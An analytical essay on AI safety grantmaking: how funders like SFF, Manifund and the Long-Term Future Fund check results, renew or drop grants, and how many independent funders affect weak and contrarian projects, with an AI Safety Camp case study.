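| ACX, first round after three years | 40 | Grantees and Alexander | 13 sent no update | None |
| ACX, second round after one year | 33 | Grantees and Alexander | 4 sent no update | None |
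| Long-Term Future Fund, 2018–19 | 23 of 28 | Sempere | Very little on 6 | Four levels of success |
| FTX regrants, after four months | 168 | Fund staff | Too early for most results | Better or worse than expected, for the program as a whole |
| Manifund, 2025 | 6 | Manifund staff | Chosen cases | Good or poor fit |
| Manifund, 2026 | 6 successes | Manifund staff, with Claude's ranking | Chosen cases | Successes only |

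A fair test would start with every grant a program made in a given period, including any that the recipient returned or never claimed. Manifund could do this fairly easily, since all its regrants are public and about 185 of them predate the 2025 cycle. Reviewers should assess each grant after the same length of time and report separately those whose outcomes are unknown, as Sempere did.

They would also need a comparison group of applicants who did not get the money. grantmaking.ai's first round could supply one, since 58 of the projects its reviewers endorsed went unfunded. With groups this small, the comparison would detect only a large benefit. It would also be imperfect, because the funder presumably chose the projects it liked best and some of the others may have found money elsewhere.

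The funder should write down what would count as success before paying, because otherwise someone can always defend a disappointing project by saying it taught somebody something. For an exploratory project, success includes finding out that an idea doesn't work. The first Timaeus grant was meant to establish whether developmental interpretability was worth pursuing, so a convincing "no" after six months would have been a good result for $143,000. Richardson judged that it was worth pursuing, but admitted to not being well placed to assess the research.

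The people who judge whether a project met that standard should have no stake in the fund's reputation. Manifund was raising money when it published its successes, and its *Who we'd like as regrantors* lists Hoogland, Long, Bloom and ChinaTalk's founder, Jordan Schneider, as people Manifund would like to give budgets to. It would be better for several outside experts who work on different research agendas to judge each project, ideally without knowing who funded it.

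Individual verdicts could stay private. Sempere showed the detailed assessments to some of the fund's managers but published only the totals and two examples, because a mistaken public verdict could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk. An outside panel could do the same and let a second panel check a sample of its verdicts.

To test the claim about contrarian research, the fund would also have to record each judge's opinion before the decision. Reviewers could then compare projects that had one enthusiastic supporter with projects that most judges liked. SFF already collects judges' scores in every round, so it could run this comparison on its old grants without changing how it makes new ones. To compare many-judge funds with a large foundation, the same reviewers would also have to assess Coefficient Giving's grants of similar size and age.

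## Do part-time grantmakers check results and stop funding?

Many-judge funding programs require little reporting from grantees once they have been paid, which makes old grants harder to review. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) tells applicants that it has no reporting requirements because it only recommends grants, though the charity or donor account that sends the money may set its own. SFF generally doesn't track what grantees do afterwards, and since nearly all its grants are for general support, grantees often haven't promised specific work to compare with the results.

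When an organisation reapplies, the Recommenders therefore learn about its past year mainly from the new application and their own contacts. An organisation that loses its funding may never find out why, because SFF gives feedback only to applicants it has recommended.

Manifund publishes much more, including each regrantor's reasons for a grant, but all of this comes before the money is paid out. Grantees can add progress updates and a closing report to the same public page, but once they have withdrawn the money, Manifund has none left to withhold if they don't report.

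The Long-Term Future Fund used to publish payout reports describing its grants. The last one covers May 2023 to March 2024, according to Manifund, so no report covers the fund's final 29 months. At its usual pace, the fund would have made between 110 and 180 grants in that time. A public database lists grants up to mid-2026, but it doesn't match the fund's own chart. For 2026, the database lists 13 grants worth $0.69m, while the chart shows 18 worth $1.52m. The Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the Long-Term Future Fund, has promised its first quarterly report by the end of the year.

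Judges may check results more often than the sparse public record shows. A regrantor could talk to a grantee every month without writing anything down. But those conversations only inform that regrantor, and the next person asked to fund the project has to start again.

### How much time is there to check?

If each of the 14 regrantors in Manifund's 2025 cycle worked the minimum of five hours a month, together they would have spent 1,050 hours over 15 months on 146 grants, or about seven hours per grant. SFF's twelve Recommenders are expected to work 30 hours each, or 360 hours in total, in a round. The table's figure for Coefficient Giving is based on an assumed 1,800 hours a year for each of the 43 staff now on its AI teams.

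| Judges | Hours per grant | Hours per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Manifund regrantors, 2025 cycle | 7 | 52 |
| SFF Recommenders, 2025 | 4 | 1 |
| Coefficient Giving's AI teams, 2025 grants | about 330 | 19 |

These hours cover everything from finding a project to writing it up, and Coefficient's hours also include research and strategy. Coefficient's teams may also have been smaller in 2025. Even so, regrantors seem to have plenty of time for the money they handle. Following up on each grant for two hours would take just over a quarter of that time, which is a lot to ask of someone with a full-time job but not impossible.

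SFF's panel is much shorter on time. If the 2026 Recommenders had spent two hours looking into each of the 88 grants from 2025, they would have used 176 hours, nearly half their total, before reading any new applications. SFF's ten staff could do some of this work, but SFF's policy is that they don't.

Full-time staff don't guarantee much checking either. BlueDot Impact made about 1,250 grants in the first ten months of 2026. Each full-time person assigned to them would have added little more than an hour of staff time per grant.

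Checking results also requires someone who remembers what a grant was for. SFF's named Main Track judges all changed between 2024 and 2025, and the new ones received no file of results. When the Long-Term Future Fund closed, it passed its live applications to Lightcone Commons, so a grantee hoping for a renewal may have faced judges who had never seen the original grant. Large foundations also hand over programs, as Coefficient Giving did in September 2026 when it transferred its program for people changing careers to BlueDot.

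### Why most grants just run out

A funder can cancel a grant and keep the unpaid money, or it can let the grant run out and not renew it. A project can also end without any decision by the funder, because the work is done, the idea fails or the people leave.

Many-judge funders seem to rarely cancel grants. In the clearest case, SFF withdrew its recommendation for an independent researcher in October 2026 over public statements, not results. Small grants leave little money to cancel. If a regrantor pays $14,000 for four months' work and the project goes wrong in the third month, most of the money has gone, and asking for the rest back would cause a lot of ill feeling over a few thousand dollars. The regrantor will usually decline to fund the next four months instead.

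A funder can easily decline to renew a short grant, but short grants take time away from research. The Transformative AI Fund says it replies in six to eight weeks, so someone on a six-month grant has to apply for more money after about four months, possibly before they have much to report.

A simple model shows the trade-off. Suppose one project in five fails each year, and a failed project keeps spending until its grant runs out, which on average takes half the length of the grant. Suppose also that each renewal costs half a month of research time. If grants last *T* months, the time lost per project each year is

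0.2 × *T*/2 + 0.5 × 12/*T* months

Six-month grants lose 1.6 months a year, one-year grants 1.7 and three-year grants 3.8. The best length is just under eight months. If each renewal takes up six weeks, because researchers who may soon be out of work start looking for other jobs, the best length rises to about 13 months. For an established team with only a one-in-20 chance of failing each year, the best length is more than two years.

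Short grants make sense for risky new projects, but only if somebody checks the results before renewing. If a funder renews without checking, researchers still lose time to the short grants, and the funder saves no money on failed projects.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's schedule also limits how soon it can stop funding a project. It has one main round a year, with more than five months between the 2026 application deadline and the results. A project that began to fail in May could still have won another year's money based on its April application, unless a Recommender happened to hear about the trouble.

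### Who came back to SFF?

The grant lists of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) show which recipients returned in later rounds, but not why. Of the 80 recipients in the 2024 round, 35 (44%) got another recommendation in 2025, and SFF's full list also has 35 of them in 2026. Twenty-seven appear in all three rounds, eight returned only in 2025, and eight returned only in 2026. The other 37 have not returned. These counts come from matching names by hand and leave out a few doubtful cases, such as different projects at the same university.

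The table sorts the 2024 recipients by which tracks supported them that year.

| Support in 2024 | Recipients | Back in 2025 | Back in 2025 or 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track only | 23 | 9 (39%) | 12 |
| Freedom Track only | 22 | 10 (45%) | 12 |
| Fairness Track only | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Two or three tracks | 23 | 15 (65%) | 17 |
| Synthetic judge only | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 80 | 35 (44%) | 43 |

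Recipients with support from two or three tracks were nearly twice as likely to return the next year as those with support from one (65% against 35%). Later judges may have noticed that some of the judges who backed a project alone were wrong. But a project with one supporter also loses its funding if that judge leaves the panel, changes priorities or runs short of money, even if nobody has decided that the project failed. Contrarian projects are the most exposed to this, so SFF may drop them quickly without having learned anything about them.

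These explanations are hard to tell apart for the Fairness Track's grantees. None of the nine that only this track supported was funded again in the 2025 round, although at least one of the track's judges, Irene Solaiman, stayed on. Recommenders had probably added most of the nine to the 2024 round directly, so they may not have applied in 2025.

SFF doesn't publish the applications it turns down, so outsiders can't tell which of the missing recipients closed, which didn't reapply and which it refused. The ARM Fund, Longview Philanthropy and Manifund clearly had not closed, since they received no grants after 2024 but were still active in late 2026. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute received $1.6m in 2025 and nothing for itself in 2026, though the 2026 list shows it receiving money on behalf of two other projects. Some recipients may also be missing from the 2026 list because the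 company that runs the S-process declined to make some of the grants its judges wanted.

A year without a grant doesn't always mean that SFF has lost interest for good. Good Ancestors, the Australian policy group, got $171,000 in 2024, nothing in 2025 and $532,000 in 2026. The research group Simplex went from $74,000 to nothing and then to $647,000. Simplex also has the Astera Institute as a major backer, so it could probably survive a year without SFF money. A smaller group with no other donor might have broken up.

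The case of the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the US Congress for AI safety laws, is harder to interpret. SFF recommended $288,000 for it in 2024: $185,000 from the Main Track, $64,000 from the Freedom Track and $39,000 from the synthetic judge. It appears in neither later round. Only six of the 23 grantees with support from more than one track disappeared in this way, so the loss of a single champion is a less likely explanation. But SFF's list would look the same if the Center had closed, stopped applying or failed to persuade a new panel. These causes can also overlap. If a group shuts down because all its funders refused it, the closure could easily be recorded as a project ending by itself.

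Turnover was a little lower the following year. At least 45 of the 88 recipients from 2025 (51%) were funded again in 2026. But three of the eight that got $1m or more in 2025 got nothing in 2026: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI Policy Institute and RAND's technology and security centre.

### Does money lead to more money?

After judging the late-2021 round, Mowshowitz argued that a history of raising and spending money helps organisations raise more. They therefore have strong reasons to take on new tasks and grow, even beyond the size at which they can maintain the quality of their work, and little reason to stay small or to disband once they have met their goals. Mowshowitz compared them to company and government departments that always make sure to spend their whole budget.

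If this is right, SFF's returning grantees should get larger grants over time, and most do. Of the 35 that returned in 2025, 27 got more than in 2024 and eight got less. Their combined funding rose 88%, from $11.3m to $21.2m.

But the whole round grew by 81%, so most of that rise may only reflect SFF having more to give. The 27 grantees that appear in all three rounds received 44% of the money in 2024, 46% in 2025 and 43% in 2026, while their total funding more than tripled. A stable core growing with the budget fits Mowshowitz's argument, but it would also happen if these were simply the best organisations. Grants do sometimes shrink. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a policy group, received $1.6m, then $772,000 and then nothing.

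The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) matching pledges explicitly tie its funding to how much an organisation raises from other donors. Each organisation chose its own matching rate, according to SFF's results for that year. The Centre for the Governance of AI chose to receive 25 cents for each outside dollar, so it had to raise nearly $2.8m by the end of September 2026 to collect its full pledge of $696,000. A matching pledge is therefore one of the few grants that can end without anyone deciding to end it, though the outside donors may know no more than SFF does about whether the organisation's work succeeded.

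A funder could weaken a team's incentive to keep a project going by promising a few months' salary if the team concludes that its idea doesn't work, closes the project and publishes the reasons. That would cost less than another year's grant and leave a record for the next judge.

### Do full-time funders stop sooner?

Full-time staff have more time for each grant, and they can divide a large one into stages, as Coefficient Giving did for Resolution. Coefficient can then reduce the later payments, which no one can do with a $14,000 regrant.

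Large foundations also commit for longer. Coefficient's 2025 grant to BlueDot, for example, was $25.6m over three years. SFF's grantees usually ask for more money within a year or so, which gives its judges an earlier chance to say no. Outsiders can't see whether Coefficient's staff use their extra time and staged payments to end grants early.

When full-time funders publicly end funding, they mostly end whole programs, as Open Philanthropy slowly did with criminal justice reform. The Navigation Fund, technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb's foundation, once announced $20m a year for AI safety, but Manifund reports that the money doesn't seem to have materialised and that the plan is no longer on the foundation's website. The Future of Life Institute has paused its doctoral fellowships while it reassesses them. These cases don't show how long a full-time grantmaker keeps funding a single project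 that isn't working.

There is therefore no good evidence that part-time judges stop funding failing projects sooner. SFF, Manifund and Coefficient Giving publish what they gave and when, but not when a project first showed signs of trouble, so outsiders can't measure how long they took to stop funding it. As a first step, SFF could publish how many of each year's grantees reapplied and how many of those it refused, without naming anyone. These figures would show how much of the 56% turnover after 2024 resulted from the judges' decisions.

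## Does having many funders keep weak projects alive?

A team that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) drops can apply to Manifund, Lightcone Commons or BlueDot. A field with many funders may therefore keep paying for work that a single funder would have stopped funding.

In the champion-rule example, a contrarian project had a 10% chance of persuading each of ten independent judges, and so a 65.1% chance of persuading at least one. Suppose the judges are separate funders, and the project needs new money every year, when all ten consider it afresh. Its chance of surviving three annual renewals is 0.651³, or about 28%, compared with 0.1³, or 0.1%, if it had only one funder to ask.

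Weak projects gain much less. Each had a 2% chance with one judge and an 18% chance with ten, so its chance of being funded three years in a row is 0.18³, or 0.6%. Of that example's 20 strong and 980 weak projects, the ten funders would back 13 strong and 179 weak ones in the first year. By the third year, five or six of each would be left. About four fifths of the money spent on weak projects would go out in the first year, so these funders would start many weak projects but keep few of them alive.

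The answer depends on whether funders reassess projects at renewal. If they all stick to their first opinions, every project they fund in the first year will still have money in the third. The table shows a project's chance of surviving three renewals under different assumptions.

| Funders | Strong project | Weak project |
|---|---|---|
| One, judging afresh each year | 0.1% | almost 0 |
| Ten independent, judging afresh | 28% | 0.6% |
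| Ten with scores correlated at 0.5, judging afresh | about 7% | about 0.2% |
| Ten in turn, each refusal halving the next funder's chance of saying yes | 0.7% | almost 0 |
| One, never changing its mind | 10% | 2% |
| Ten independent, never changing their minds | 65% | 18% |

Real funders fall somewhere between judging a project afresh each time and never changing their minds. Those that collect few results from grantees have little new to judge, so they probably rarely change their minds. If funders hear about one another's refusals and react strongly, a good project that most of them have misjudged is not much more likely to be funded with ten funders than with one.

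### When the most optimistic funder decides

A project that only wastes its grant is a limited loss, but a project can also do harm. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by spraying aerosols into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits outweigh the harms and goes ahead, which cools the planet for everybody. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or biased, because when any one actor can go ahead, the one with the most optimistic estimate decides for all of them.

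In their model, each actor's estimate is the true value plus a random error, and an actor goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single actor goes ahead by mistake 16% of the time. At least one of four does so about 50% of the time, and at least one of ten 82%.

The unilateralist's curse hurts even those who refused to take part, whereas the winner's curse hurts only the winner. Funders should therefore worry about the unilateralist's curse when funding lobbying or research that might speed up dangerous capabilities. It matters much less for a $50,000 grant that produces a useless theorem, which wastes only one funder's money and a researcher's time.

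One remedy Bostrom and colleagues propose requires no communication between actors. Each actor asks what the project is probably worth if everyone else thinks it is a bad idea. In an example where the true values also follow a bell curve, four actors should each go ahead only if their estimate is at least about 1. This cuts the chance that someone goes ahead with the harmful project above from 50% to 9%, while a project truly worth +1 would still go ahead 94% of the time. A funder considering risky advocacy can therefore be much more cautious when others could also fund it.

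The curse also works in reverse. If any one of four actors can block a project worth +1, they will wrongly block it about half the time, because the most pessimistic actor decides. Funders would have the same problem if they all treated one negative verdict as final.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly favour restraint, since mavericks have made a lot of progress against their peers' wishes. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* centres its reply on that concession. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone helped them. AI safety funders who already prize contrarian bets are probably less deferential than those societies were.

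### What a refusal tells the next funder

Suppose a funder thinks a project is equally likely to be strong or weak, then learns that another funder refused it. In the example, each funder refuses 90% of strong projects and 98% of weak ones, so one refusal should lower the chance that the project is strong only from 50% to 48%. Nine independent refusals would lower it to 32%, and one acceptance after those nine would raise it to 70%. A refusal is stronger evidence that a project is weak if it comes from a funder that rarely refuses strong ones. If that funder accepts 90% of strong projects and 30% of weak ones, its refusal lowers the chance from 50% to about 13%.

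Linch (2023) warns in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* that other grantmakers sometimes have a reason for not funding a fairly well-known project. Linch worked with the Long-Term Future Fund as a volunteer and contractor, and had seen applications that outside donors had not. A new donor who looks for neglected projects will find a disproportionate number that others have already examined and declined. The warning matters less for applicants who have never sought funding before. Linch also thinks that more funders would bring wider networks, faster decisions and less fear of criticising any one of them.

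Positive assessments of applicants reach other funders more easily than negative ones. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) recommends giving organisations more than Tallinn gave them, to help them find other donors. SFF doesn't publish a list of applicants it advises against funding. Manifund lets people vote proposals up or down to help regrantors choose which to read, but a downvote doesn't explain what is wrong. Evaluators at Lightcone Commons can look up the public comments on proposals imported from Manifund. In its first round, grantmaking.ai set aside $100,000 as grantmaking budgets for the people who left the best comments.

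Much of the rest is shared privately. According to Mowshowitz, Lightcone Commons requires participants to keep confidences. Judges also carry their opinions from one fund to the next. Habryka has helped give away over $150m through SFF, the Long-Term Future Fund, the ARM Fund and Lightspeed Grants. If a judge who has worked with that many funds thinks badly of an applicant, the same opinion may reach several of them even if no one passes on a file.

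Private conversations can reveal dishonesty that nobody would dare mention in public, and they are hard to replace for that purpose. They work badly for sharing judgments of research taste, because the applicant can't respond and later funders can't tell how old the judgments are or how many people reached them independently.

### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp has run since 2018. Newcomers join small online teams and work part-time on a project for about three months. The ninth edition, in early 2024, had 130 participants on 26 projects, from agent foundations to copyright lawsuits, according to an appeal by the camp. The organisers favour variety by accepting any project with a reasonable plan and no serious risk of harm.

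The Long-Term Future Fund gave the camp $85,000 in 2021 but rejected a later application. Habryka, who assessed the later application, explained why in the discussion of *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*. The camp had begun to depend more on its project leads, and Habryka was unexcited by nearly all of them and thought them markedly worse than in earlier years. Habryka considered funding only the promising teams but decided there were too few. Habryka still thought well of the fund's earlier grants to the camp.

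Another critic pointed out that only two of the papers the camp listed were from 2022 or later, and that the most talented newcomers now went to MATS. The organisers replied that the camp exists to train people, and that MATS turns away many who are worth training. A former participant guessed that MATS cost about 50 times as much and had more impact, though not 50 times more. Another, who worked at Apollo Research, said four of the six people on its interpretability team had been to a camp.

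The camp also paid Arb Research for an assessment, which preliminarily estimated a cost of $12,000 to $30,000 per new AI safety researcher. Arb assigned the work to someone with no ties to the camp, but the camp counts Arb among the organisations that grew out of it, so the estimate is hardly independent.

Many of the warmest testimonials don't answer Habryka's criticism, because they come from people who attended before the change that worried him. A better reply is in *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, a Manifund proposal by Remmelt Ellen, one of the organisers. It reports that a policy project from the eighth camp, in 2023, later raised $584,000 from SFF, Open Philanthropy and AISTOF. That seems to be the edition Habryka advised against funding. The project may have been one of the few he liked, and raising money doesn't prove that it did any good, but three funders with different tastes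 thought it worth backing.

Small donors on Manifund kept the camp going, giving $65,500 for the tenth edition and $45,115 for the eleventh. Most knew that larger funders had declined. Austin Chen gave $1,000 but admitted to not understanding why others weren't keen, and asked whether quality had fallen as Habryka claimed. Another donor offered $500, partly because the offer would count only if others together gave about 30 times as much. An alumnus gave $5,500 after deciding to ignore the usual funders, who this donor thought had repeatedly been wrong about the camp.

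SFF's judges gave the camp $30,000 in Speculation Grants in the year before that appeal but nothing from the main round. In 2025 the Freedom Track recommended $200,000, including a $110,000 matching pledge, while SFF lists nothing from the Main Track, the Fairness Track or the synthetic judge. Mowshowitz and Nell Watson sat on the Freedom Track in both years, but it had far more money in 2025, so the earlier refusal may have reflected a shortage of money more than a low opinion of the camp. Watson had taken part in several camps and donated $200, so SFF's conflict rule may have kept Watson out of the decision. The Main Track's zero is also ambiguous, because judges take turns in the S-process.

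Mowshowitz publicly called AI Safety Camp the gold standard "by all accounts", which is mostly a report of other people's opinions. The camp later printed this praise at the top of Ellen's *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, just above SFF's offer to match donations. Mowshowitz may also have helped recommend that offer. By the time of a later appeal linked to Manifund, only $50,000 of the match was left.

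On this evidence the camp looks disputed, but it doesn't look like a failed project that too many funders have kept alive. It is cheap for donors, but it also takes participants' time. If 130 people each spend ten hours a week on it for twelve weeks, they use 15,600 hours, or nearly nine years of full-time work. Whether that time is well spent depends on what they would have done otherwise. The tenth edition received 405 applications, and funders would learn more from following both the accepted and rejected applicants than from more testimonials.

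### What applicants pay for a second chance

An applicant who approaches the ten funders in turn, with a 0.1 chance at each, will send an average of 6.5 applications before being accepted or running out of funders. If each application takes two days, applying takes 13 working days a year. Because some forms are much longer than others, small projects may choose funders by the length of their forms.

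The money also arrives in separate amounts that AI Safety Camp can't always spend where it needs to. After FTX collapsed, the camp froze $255,000 in case creditors demanded it back, according to its funding appeal. It still had $99,000 from SFF, but that was only for participants' stipends, and it had nothing for salaries. One of its three staff had to leave, and the other two ran the next edition as volunteers. For the eleventh edition, Ellen offered donors four versions of the program. The organisers would support ten projects informally with $15,000, run a camp of 25 projects with $40,000, and hire a third organiser with $70,000. With $300,000, they could pay stipends.

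The $45,115 they raised was enough for a camp but not for the third organiser. Many small donors can keep a project going on so little money that it struggles to do good work, and later funders may blame the idea for problems caused by the lack of money. Ellen thinks the two worst camps were the third and fourth, which ran on very little money, though burnout and the pandemic also hurt them.

Funders with different tastes also push a project towards different work. Some AI Safety Camp projects try to slow or stop AI development. The camp lets anyone who gives at least $5,000 choose a line of work to fund, and two donors gave $15,000 specifically for these projects. Chen was reluctant to give more, partly because of these projects. Earmarking is more honest than describing the camp differently to each donor, and it lets people who disagree support the parts they like. But it doesn't pay for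 the organisers unless somebody also funds the camp as a whole.

### Shared forms, end dates and published reasons

A common application would spare applicants most of those 13 days. It would also bring in more weak proposals because applying would be easier, and a shared file could spread one funder's mistake to the others. Funders could limit the spread of mistakes by sharing the proposal and checked facts about the applicant right away, but hiding their verdicts from one another until each has recorded its own.

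End dates are harder to enforce. A project could agree with its first funders to close on a certain date unless, for example, a fifth of its participants are working in AI safety a year later. Another funder could still keep it running, but would know that it had missed its own target. AI Safety Camp instead announced that it would stop if donations fell short. That rule closes a project when donors lose interest, which may have little to do with its results.

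Published reasons seem the most useful of the three. Before Habryka's comment, the organisers could tell donors only that a grantmaker had guessed he was "not currently super interested" in most of their projects. The full explanation gave the organisers something to answer and donors a specific worry to check. A lead funder could routinely publish its reasons after showing the applicant a draft, and other funders would remain free to disagree. EA Funds could easily add common reasons for refusal to the Transformative AI Fund's promised quarterly reports.

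When funders give reasons for refusing a project, they should distinguish doubts about the project from their own constraints. *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* suggests that Coefficient Giving publish which projects its staff consider worthwhile but Moskovitz doesn't want to fund. The next funder shouldn't count such a refusal against the applicant. If a funder refuses because a project might do harm, it should tell the other funders privately before any of them pays, since the project needs only one funder to go ahead.
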